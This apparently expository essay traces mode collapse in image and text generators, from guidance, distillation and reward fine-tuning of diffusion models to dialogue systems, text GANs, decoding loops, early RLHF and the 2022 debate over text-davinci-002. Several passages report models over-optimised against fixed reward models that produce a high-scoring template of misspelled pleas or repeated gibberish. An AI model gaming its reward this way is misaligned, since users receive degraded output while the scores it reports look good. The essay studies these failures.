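p̃(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) p(c|x)^w

The factor p(c|x) is the probability that a classifier derived from the model would give to the label. Suppose that half of a model's pictures for "malamute" show the dog close up, with p(c|x) = 0.99, and half show it far away in the snow, with p(c|x) = 0.60. At w = 3, the close-ups make up 82% of the output, and at w = 7 they make up 97%. The distant pictures also show malamutes correctly, and they become rarer only because they are harder to classify. In an illustration with three bell-shaped classes, Ho and Salimans showed that guidance also pushes each class away from the others, so it shifts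 the distribution as well as narrowing it.

Guidance improves the match between image and prompt but can worsen FID and recall. In *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024), increasing guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its caption, from 0.229 to 0.281. FID improved from 28.2 to 11.8 and then worsened to 15.9, much as it did under truncation in BigGAN. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured recall separately and found that it fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Choosing the starting noise more carefully, as the paper proposes, raised diversity at every guidance weight tested, so the network could still make at least some of the images that guidance had suppressed.

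Diversity has not changed in the same direction across all newer systems. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) varied guidance and other sampling settings to find the best combinations of prompt consistency, diversity and realism that each text-to-image system could reach. Newer systems followed prompts better and produced more realistic images, but the images were significantly less diverse. On a dataset of images from around the world, the first latent diffusion models tended to do better than later ones even on consistency and realism. For models that generate images of ImageNet classes, however, *Back to Basics* (2025) lists a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.57 for DiT-XL/2, from 2022, compared with 0.78 and 0.67 for a newer model. Despite its lower precision, the newer model had half the FID, 1.13 compared with 2.27.

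### Distillation to a few steps

Running a large network dozens of times per image takes a lot of computation, so developers train a "student" to reproduce the work of the original model, the "teacher", in a few steps. A popular method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), aims to minimize the reverse KL between the student's images and the teacher's. As with flows, all the samples come from the model being trained, so a student that has dropped a mode gets no gradient to recover it, as *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) argues.

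Which mode survives depends on both its size and how closely the student can imitate it. In the general formula in *CoDMD*, the penalty for imperfectly copying one component is −log of the component's share plus the mismatch. The share term is 0.51 nats for a component with a 60% share and 0.92 nats for one with a 40% share, so copying the smaller component gives a lower total penalty if its mismatch is smaller by more than 0.41 nats.

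Measured losses are milder than this worst case. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity as one minus the average feature similarity among ten images generated from the same prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.269 with guidance, and its four-step DMD student scored 0.214. Replacing only the student's first step with teacher steps raised diversity to 0.312, above the teacher's score. The student's remaining three steps could therefore still produce varied images.

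Tang and colleagues then trained 72,192 extra parameters, 0.004% of the student's size, to bring its first step closer to the teacher's. Diversity rose to 0.294 and FID improved from 37.4 to 33.5, while two scores for human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%. The success of such a small correction suggests that the student had not lost the ability to generate the missing images. In *sDMD*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) instead changed the DMD objective by adding a term related to the Wasserstein distance. They reported more varied samples from several large image and video models.

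### Fine-tuning on a reward

Developers also fine-tune diffusion models to raise a score, such as a network's prediction of how much people will like an image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced only very similar, high-scoring ones. Their method computes how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights directly, without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of this collapse. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which can learn to reject repeated images, the scoring network doesn't change during training.

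In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of diversity in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was PickScore, which predicts human preferences. The table shows the normalized reward, the average difference between images according to DreamSim (a learned measure of visual similarity), and the Vendi Score, which is roughly the effective number of distinct images.

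| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 |

The KL penalty recovered little of the lost variety. Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, adds a reward for differing from the rest of the group, among other changes. It did better on every measure but still lost more than a quarter of the original DreamSim diversity, even though it was trained partly on that measure.

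GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two images with rewards of 0.740 and 0.741, the higher-scoring image is reinforced as strongly as if the rewards had been 0.2 and 0.9. Small, perhaps meaningless, differences in score can thus keep narrowing the range of outputs.

An entropy bonus, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not help here in its usual form. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, point out that each sampling step in these models adds noise of a fixed size to an average that the network predicts. Fine-tuning changes only the average, so the entropy of each step stays the same even if the model ends up drawing only one face. They instead measured variety in the features of a perceptual network and used that measure to preserve variety.

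Writers don't agree on a name for this narrowing. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) calls it mode collapse, while Liu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues call it diversity collapse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also uses "diversity collapse", and reserves "semantic collapse" for images whose content becomes unrecognizable. The choice of name matters because fine-tuning changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal model under this objective produces only the highest-scoring image, assuming there is just one. GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. The fine-tuned model has dropped modes found in the original photographs, but it may still cover every mode of the new objective's optimum.

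### Objective and architecture

Within one family of models, changing the objective is often enough to cause or reduce mode collapse. Flows trained with reverse KL lose modes that they can learn when trained on good samples, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's Vendi Score fell by half with no change to its network design. Architecture also has some effect. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), DiT-XL/2 had higher recall than two earlier latent diffusion models at every guidance strength tested. In most comparisons between families, the network, training and sampling all differ, so their effects can't be separated.

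Xiao and colleagues came closest to a controlled test with the denoising diffusion GAN, a hybrid that removes noise in a few large steps and uses an adversarial loss to train the generator for each step. They based the generator on NCSN++, a network designed for diffusion models. With a single step, which makes the model an ordinary GAN, recall on CIFAR-10 was only 0.19, while diffusion models from the paper that introduced NCSN++ reached 0.59. The architecture alone therefore didn't preserve variety. But with the same adversarial loss, recall rose to 0.54 with two steps and 0.57 with four, so the type of loss alone doesn't determine variety either.

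A likely reason is that the discriminator in the multi-step version sees the noisy image along with the generator's cleaner version of it. A generator that always drew the same dog would fail, because the dog wouldn't match most of the noisy images. The noisy images used in training come from real photographs, so the generator has to respond to each photograph in turn, as an ordinary diffusion model does. A one-step GAN starts from random numbers unconnected to any particular photograph, and can leave some photographs out without any single output looking wrong.

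## 2015 to 2020: dull and repetitive text before aligned chatbots

Text generators lost variety several times, for different reasons, before anyone built an aligned chatbot. Dialogue systems answered most questions with the same evasive reply, text GANs wrote a narrow range of sentences, and language models got stuck repeating themselves. Some of the first models trained on human preferences produced text that followed a single strange template. Assistants built from large pretrained models have since replaced nearly all of these systems, but developers still use two of the remedies from this period, nucleus sampling and the KL penalty.

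### "I don't know"

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, studied systems in which one network reads a message and another writes the reply. They trained these systems by maximum likelihood on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. The systems chose replies using beam search, which looks for a highly probable text. At each step, beam search extends every partial reply it has kept by one token and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable results (200 in the main experiments), continuing until the replies are complete.

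The subtitle model gave "I don't know." as its top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five" ranked lower among the candidates. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock replies, two of which contained that phrase, made up 32% of the output.

A broad distribution can produce this result. Suppose a model answers "What is your name?" with "I don't know" 5% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 100 names. Each name then has a probability of 0.95%. Random sampling gives a name 95% of the time, but a search for the most probable reply always gives "I don't know".

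Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply T that has the most mutual information with the message S:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The second term penalises replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, suppose "I don't know" makes up 2% of all replies and each name 0.01%. With λ = 0.5, "I don't know" scores −1.04 and each name scores −0.05, so the reply is a name.

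By Bayes' theorem, the same choice maximises (1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T). The new term, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that this probability is low for "I don't know" because that reply fits almost any message, which makes the original one hard to guess.

Both formulas needed adjustments. The first also penalised fluent wording and led to ungrammatical replies, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. For the second, they generated candidate replies by beam search and reranked them with a model trained to predict messages from replies. The table shows their results on Twitter. BLEU measures the overlap with replies that people wrote, and the last column is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the number of words.

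| How the program chose replies | BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search for the most probable reply | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Most probable word at each step | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| Penalty on common replies | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Reranking by p(S\|T) | 5.22 | 0.270 |

Human judges also slightly preferred the reranked replies to those from ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues had told the judges to favour specific replies, so this preference mainly confirms that the reranked replies were more specific.

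Li and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective for the dull replies. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives a similar account, in which maximum likelihood averages out the replies in the training data. But a model that assigns a probability to every reply doesn't have to average them, unlike an autoencoder that has to output a single shade of grey. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the search method also contributed. They trained the reply model by maximum likelihood and applied their new objective only when choosing replies. The simpler word-by-word search, which finds the most probable reply less reliably, already gave more varied output than beam search.

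Their remedy made replies to different messages more varied, but the program still gave the same reply whenever it received the same message. This was deliberate, since they wanted one good reply rather than several different ones. They also rejected random sampling, which they saw as adding noise to an inadequate objective.

### GANs for text

A GAN seemed a natural remedy for dull replies. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that a discriminator could easily detect a system that always says "I don't know", because people don't talk that way. Researchers also hoped GANs would solve exposure bias. A model trained to maximize likelihood learns to continue real text, but when it generates text it has to continue its own output, including its mistakes.

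However, the image method doesn't carry over directly to text. A discriminator's slope shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the score, but a word can't change slightly into another word. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this by treating the generator as a reinforcement-learning system that receives the discriminator's score as its reward:

1. The generator writes a sentence one token at a time.
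2. After each token, the program completes the sentence at random several times. The discriminator's average score for these completions is the token's reward, R_t.
3. Training lowers −Σ R_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens), which raises the probability of tokens x_t that earned high rewards.
4. The discriminator trains on the new sentences and on real ones.

Goodfellow had compared generator training with reinforcement learning, and text generators were now actually trained that way. A good sentence that the generator never writes has no effect on this training, as with flows trained by reverse KL.

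*MaskGAN* (2018) describes mode dropping as worse in text than in images, because text has modes at many levels, from word pairs to idioms. Its remedy was to delete parts of real sentences and have the generator fill the gaps. This tied each output to one real sentence, much as the denoising diffusion GAN later tied each output to a photograph.

Most early papers on text GANs measured only the quality of the samples. Yu and colleagues generated training data with an "oracle", a network with random weights, and scored the trained model's samples by their exact probability under the oracle. A model that repeated one highly probable sequence would therefore get an excellent score.

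*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how serious this flaw was by lowering the temperature of an ordinary likelihood-trained model. The score is a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and the best GAN in the comparison scored 6.91. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001, where it wrote practically the same sequence every time.

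Measuring quality and variety separately doesn't settle the comparison either. The table gives results for models trained on news text. BLEU-5 measures how well a model's word sequences, up to five words long, match real news, and Self-BLEU-5 measures how well they match the model's other sentences. Higher BLEU-5 and lower Self-BLEU-5 are better.

| Source | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
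| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood-trained model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN wrote almost the same sentence every time. The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN on both quality and variety, but its output was less varied than SeqGAN's, so these figures alone can't rank it against SeqGAN. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One model is clearly better than another if it has higher quality at every level of variety.

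They built their own GAN from the useful parts of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations of it, compared with 50 for the likelihood-trained model. The likelihood-trained model still beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning over the whole curve, on both the oracle test and the news text. It also beat the two methods that didn't use reinforcement learning on the news text, though one of them matched it on the oracle test.

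The comparison depends on imperfect measures. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the generated text had the same BLEU score as real news, the sentences made little sense. But the ranking was the same when they measured quality by scoring the samples with a language model trained on real text, and variety by scoring real text with a language model trained on the samples. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same kind of temperature sweep for an improved GAN and found a much smaller gap. The GAN was slightly ahead on a text version of FID, although the scores based on language models still suggested that the likelihood-trained model was more varied.

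Caccia and colleagues also tracked the generator's entropy, which fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Their best GANs had the longest maximum-likelihood pretraining and then changed most slowly during adversarial training. They suggested that GAN samples had looked better than those of ordinary models because the GANs had lost entropy, while nobody had lowered the ordinary models' temperature.

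### Loops and the most probable text

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, which has about 760 million weights, to continue the openings of 5,000 web pages by up to 200 tokens. Beam search soon reduced a story about unicorns in the Andes to repetitions of the name of a Mexican university, while random sampling made it incoherent.

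The table compares ways of choosing tokens from this one model. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A value of 12 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely ones. A passage counts as repetitive if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | Self-BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
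| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| The same, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |

Beam search is designed to find probable text, and the text it found was far more probable under the model than human text. Its output had a perplexity of 1.48, compared with 12.38 for human text, which over 200 tokens makes it about 10 to the power 184 times as probable. A more thorough search could therefore not have solved the problem. The most probable sequence is not a typical one, as with the coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

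Loops sustain themselves because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, including random ones. They also conjectured that people don't write the most probable text because speakers avoid stating the obvious, so informative writing keeps moving to less predictable words.

Looping, in which a phrase repeats within one text, differs from mode collapse, which makes separate texts alike. Self-BLEU, which compares separate texts, shows that searching for probable text caused both. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a translation system receives none of the source sentence. Because every input is then empty, beam search returns the same sentence for the whole test set.

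Random sampling has the opposite problem. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they are sampled often enough to spoil the text. If unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent this, because forward KL only lightly penalises a model for giving probability to unsuitable tokens.

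Nucleus sampling removes these improbable tokens. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to total one, and draws the next token from the set. For example, if p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the program drops the last token and draws from the other three with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

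An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens. Forty tokens may be too few when hundreds of nouns would fit, and far too many when only one word makes sense. In nucleus sampling, the number rises and falls with the model's uncertainty.

Holtzman and colleagues also scored the methods with HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to test how easily a classifier can tell generated text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k sampling with 640 tokens 0.94 and unrestricted sampling 0.67. Methods that truncate the distribution give most texts a probability of zero, so they would have scored almost zero in the standard test. The researchers therefore mixed in 10% of the original distribution, which makes these scores less direct evidence of how varied each method's text is.

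### Decoding or weights

In both the dialogue systems and GPT-2, the trained model could still produce more varied text, and choosing tokens differently restored much of the missing variety without changing the weights. By contrast, the drop in entropy that Caccia and colleagues measured during GAN training was a change in the generator itself.

The two faults can produce similar output. Suppose a model has two good answers, A with a probability of 0.50 and B with 0.49, and gives junk the remaining 0.01. If the program always takes the most probable answer, users see only A, but random sampling would return B about half the time. If a model has instead learned to give A a probability of 0.98, even random sampling returns A almost every time. A tester can tell the faults apart by drawing many samples at temperature 1 with no truncation.

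Learned narrowing and the effects of sampling settings are not perfectly distinct. Some learned narrowing acts like a lower temperature and would be partly reversible, though Caccia and colleagues left open how far this was true of GANs. Training can also cancel out a sampling setting. When they raised the temperature during GAN training, which others had suggested to increase variety, the generators adapted to it. Their output at the normal temperature was then less varied than before.

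### The first models trained on human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-2, with people choosing the best of four texts. Training raised the reward minus a KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, meaning a reward for spreading probability across more texts, and it keeps the model's texts within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story-writing tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

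The penalty serves these purposes because subtracting its average, β KL(π||ρ), is the same as adding β times the entropy of π and β times the average of log ρ(y|x). The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability.

An experiment that automatically rewarded a model for positive sentiment showed why both parts matter. Without any penalty, all six published samples continued the three different story openings with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The sentiment classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. With an entropy bonus alone, the strings varied but were still gibberish.

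The penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 or 0.5 into the starting model to improve its samples, so the penalty kept the trained model close to a distribution they had already sharpened.

A milder narrowing appeared in summarisation even with the penalty. The models trained only by reinforcement learning copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying made it easy to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The models had lost variety in how they summarised, though their summaries still differed from one article to the next.

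In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to train larger models to summarise Reddit posts. They wrote that the penalty encourages the model to explore, "deterring it from collapsing to a single mode", and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. They described a preference-trained language model in terms of modes before a 2022 post gathered examples of such narrowing under the name "mode collapse". But they were stating the penalty's purpose, and their main human evaluations could not test whether it prevented collapse, because they generated summaries at temperature 0, which gave one summary per post from each model.

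They did examine what happens when the penalty is too weak. Labellers compared human-written summaries with summaries from models trained at a range of values of β. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the summaries the reward model scored higher were the ones people liked less.

The appendix shows eight summaries from one of these over-optimised models. All of them contain "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought-wise", a run of question marks and the word "pls", and most end with a plea to change someone's "dumbass" policy or behaviour. The model summarised a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics as a complaint about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and a post about a broken fridge as a complaint about a landlord who stubbornly postpones the repair.

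Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The model therefore kept one template and changed the details, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' model, when trained without a penalty, had collapsed to a single output. The appendix gives only one summary per post, so it shows that summaries of different posts were similar, but not how much repeated summaries of the same post would vary.

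Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the reward model stayed fixed during this training, so the template kept earning a high reward. Both teams could update the reward model by collecting new human comparisons of the trained model's output, and labellers would probably have rated this template poorly because it was badly written. Labellers would have more trouble noticing a well-written template, because each comparison showed summaries of only one post.

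## 2022 to 2023: the term is applied to aligned language models

On 8 November 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher who worked there. Janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving the same answers, and called this mode collapse after the fault in GANs. The model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions, and janus compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

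The post uses "mode collapse" for "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". It takes the name from GANs but doesn't claim that GANs and language models fail for the same reason. The definition doesn't mention a target distribution. In most of the examples, janus judged text-davinci-002 by how much it differed from davinci, although OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to behave differently.

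### Bugs, lawyers and the number 97

The first example was the question "are bugs real?". At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar answers each time, saying that there is no one answer. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template. Many of the tokens in these answers had probabilities above 99%. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 99%, the model produces the same text 61% of the time, compared with only 0.5% of the time at 90% per token.

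The evasive template was less dominant than the example suggests. When one commenter asked the question by itself, the answer began with "Yes" 38% of the time, with "There" (usually leading to "There is no simple answer") 36% of the time, and with "Bugs are real" 12% of the time. When the commenter asked for a clear and concise answer, the model gave a straightforward one more than 95% of the time, but it still produced only a few different answers.

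At first, janus suspected that the fine-tuning data contained many diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and that the model was overusing them. A different kind of prompt cast doubt on this explanation. The prompt was the start of a "greentext", a type of short first-person story from the forum 4chan, about a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. The lawyer left in almost every continuation, even though the story had barely started. OpenAI's training examples were unlikely to include many such stories, so janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text the fine-tuning didn't cover.

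Another test prompted davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. When the prompt was reworded, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%.

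People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person shouldn't necessarily choose each number equally often. To avoid this problem, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. The model still favoured the highest number. A commenter who tried a six-sided die found that text-davinci-002 gave six a probability of more than 73%. The die test is the post's closest parallel to mode collapse in a GAN, because the target distribution is known.

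The model could still produce fairly evenly distributed numbers in some settings. When the prompt looked like a Python interpreter session, its numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's, but the same code worked much less well inside a chat. Questions and instructions were very likely to trigger the narrowing, and examples in the prompt could sometimes prevent it. For instance, Riley Goodside had found that GPT-3 described the shapes of different letters with the same few rectangles and lines. He didn't say which GPT-3 model he had used, but janus recognised the style of text-davinci-002 and got fairly accurate descriptions from it by first showing it examples that described each letter differently.

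### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people who heard about these results suggested that OpenAI's training had simply lowered the model's effective temperature, but the random numbers are evidence against this. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more even or less even without changing their order. The most likely number was 97 for one model and 42 for the other, and janus saw no correlation between their rankings of the numbers. The comparison with davinci isn't perfect, because text-davinci-002 probably started from a later base model, code-davinci-002. But janus reported that code-davinci-002's probabilities for the numbers were similar to davinci's and also uncorrelated with those of text-davinci-002.

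Raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if training had only lowered the temperature. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers to "are bugs real?" hardly changed. At 1.9, they stayed close to the usual template at first but soon turned into nonsense.

Suppose, for example, that the template's next token has a probability of about 99%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001%.

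| Temperature | Template token | Sensible alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

At 1.9, the program draws an unsuitable token about once every four steps, more often than it draws a sensible alternative. Each sensible alternative is far more probable than any single unsuitable token, but there are far more unsuitable tokens.

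*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that most of the top-ranked tokens in text-davinci-002's lists were still reasonable, even where their probabilities had shrunk to almost zero. The failure of higher temperatures therefore doesn't prove that training had erased the other answers. In the example, a program that discarded the unsuitable tokens before raising the temperature to 1.9 would draw a sensible alternative 21% of the time. Another fix janus considered was to lower the probability of any almost certain token, but this doesn't work in general because some tokens should be almost certain, such as the second half of a word.

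### Attractors

The post borrowed a second term, "attractor", from the study of dynamical systems. There it means a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a pendulum with friction returns to hanging straight down. To look for attractors in text, janus used the following procedure:

1. Generate an answer at temperature 0.
2. Change a word or phrase in the middle of it.
3. Delete everything after the change and let the model continue at temperature 0.
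4. Compare the new ending with the old one.

The original answer to a variation of the bugs question ended with the statement that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. After janus changed one word early in the answer, the new text ended with almost the same sentence. After a larger change, the answer included the claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake "mere shadows" for substance, but its last sentence was identical to the original. Eventually one edit led to a different ending, in which bugs were probably real, but the model still gave most tokens very high probabilities.

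No comparable attractors appeared in davinci, even at low temperatures. There were few examples, though, and one commenter noted that the sentences janus edited had little bearing on the final one. An essay that lists two opposing views can sensibly end the same way whatever the views are. At low temperatures, base models also tend strongly to fall into the repeating loops that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

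The most extreme case in the post is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model had to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

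Christiano suggested in the comments that the sentiment network was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding got the highest score however the story began. Similarly, a GAN's generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the highest-scoring image. He thought text-davinci-002 had instead learned to satisfy each request, and different requests have different best answers. It therefore lost variety mainly among repeated answers to the same prompt, while the wedding model also gave similar answers to different prompts.

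From this contrast, janus guessed that a model trained with RLHF first develops separate attractors for different kinds of prompt, and that these merge into one as training continues. The only evidence was the anecdote and the over-optimised summariser described by Stiennon and colleagues, which used one template for every post. The anecdote is weak evidence because janus retold it from memory, OpenAI published no samples, and Christiano said the team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction.

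### The model that had not had RLHF

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within two weeks, several credible sources told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. The mistake was easy to make because an OpenAI paper had given the name InstructGPT to models trained with RLHF, and the company's documentation also called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model. OpenAI did mention in a side note to a blog post that the versions available to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" method. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had corrected the assumption.

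OpenAI explained the method, which it called FeedME, in late November. FeedME used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on answers written by people and on answers from OpenAI's models that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

The correction doesn't change the observations, which were of text-davinci-002's answers and not of how OpenAI trained it. But they no longer show that reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. If anything, they suggest that reinforcement learning isn't necessary, because fine-tuning on selected answers can narrow a model too. Suppose a model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and labellers give top marks to 60% of the As and 30% of the Bs. Two thirds of the selected answers are then A, and a model that imitates them perfectly will give A two thirds of the time. If its own answers go through the same selection, the share of A rises to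 80% in the second round and 97% in the fifth. B can nearly disappear this way even if the labellers don't object to it and only give it top marks less often than A.

The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told a commenter that the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. Some of those earlier models may have been trained with RLHF. If so, RLHF could have made their answers similar, and a model fine-tuned on those answers could have learned the same pattern. OpenAI didn't release the answers or say exactly which models wrote them, so outsiders couldn't test this.

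### Is the narrowing a fault?

In the comments on the post, Christiano argued that much of the loss of variety was intended. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. A base model might answer "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest, while an assistant should answer "Probably" every time. The base model's answers have an entropy of 0.50 nats and the assistant's have none, yet a user who asks once learns more from "Probably", because its wording conveys the uncertainty that the base model shows only across many samples.

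This is a good reason not to treat every fall in entropy as a loss, but Christiano also gave several cases where lower entropy is a loss. A user may want to choose a favourite from several drafts. Some methods for solving problems draw many answers and take a majority vote, which gains nothing if the answers are all the same. Researchers may want to study the text that a base model predicts. He also doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to say "Probably" consistently, and expected it to say "Yes" every time, which would hide the uncertainty completely.

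The argument doesn't justify the model's biased die rolls, because a user who asks for a roll wants a random number. Christiano attributed the bias to the reward model scoring each answer separately, so that a six scores well however often the model rolls it. He thought a model could still learn to randomise in this setting, but that it might take orders of magnitude more human labels. His explanation concerns RLHF, which OpenAI hadn't used for this model, but FeedME's labellers also rated each answer separately.

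Christiano also guessed that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give the answer it would have given at temperature 0, since that answer is the most likely to be reasonable. This fits the high confidence that janus observed, but it doesn't easily explain why the fine-tuned model favoured the number 97, which wasn't davinci's most likely answer.

### The reply of March 2023

After OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF, researchers could compare it with text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, another post from Conjecture, made this comparison in March 2023. It involved four models with confusingly similar names:

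| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3, trained only to predict text |
| code-davinci-002 | A later base model, and the starting point of the two models below |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on highly rated answers (FeedME) |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF |

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defined the term measurably, as a large increase in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its output. Its main tests used prompts for random numbers and measured the entropy of the next token. OpenAI's interface didn't reveal the probability of every token, so the post could give only a range for each entropy. The upper end was based on the assumption that the hidden probability was spread evenly over tokens other than the numbers from 0 to 100.

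Text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on janus's original prompt. The post then compared the models on four prompts, two from janus and two that imitated computer sessions, and found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. It concluded that fine-tuning had probably caused the collapse in text-davinci-002 on janus's two prompts, and that RLHF didn't appear to make collapse more likely than fine-tuning did.

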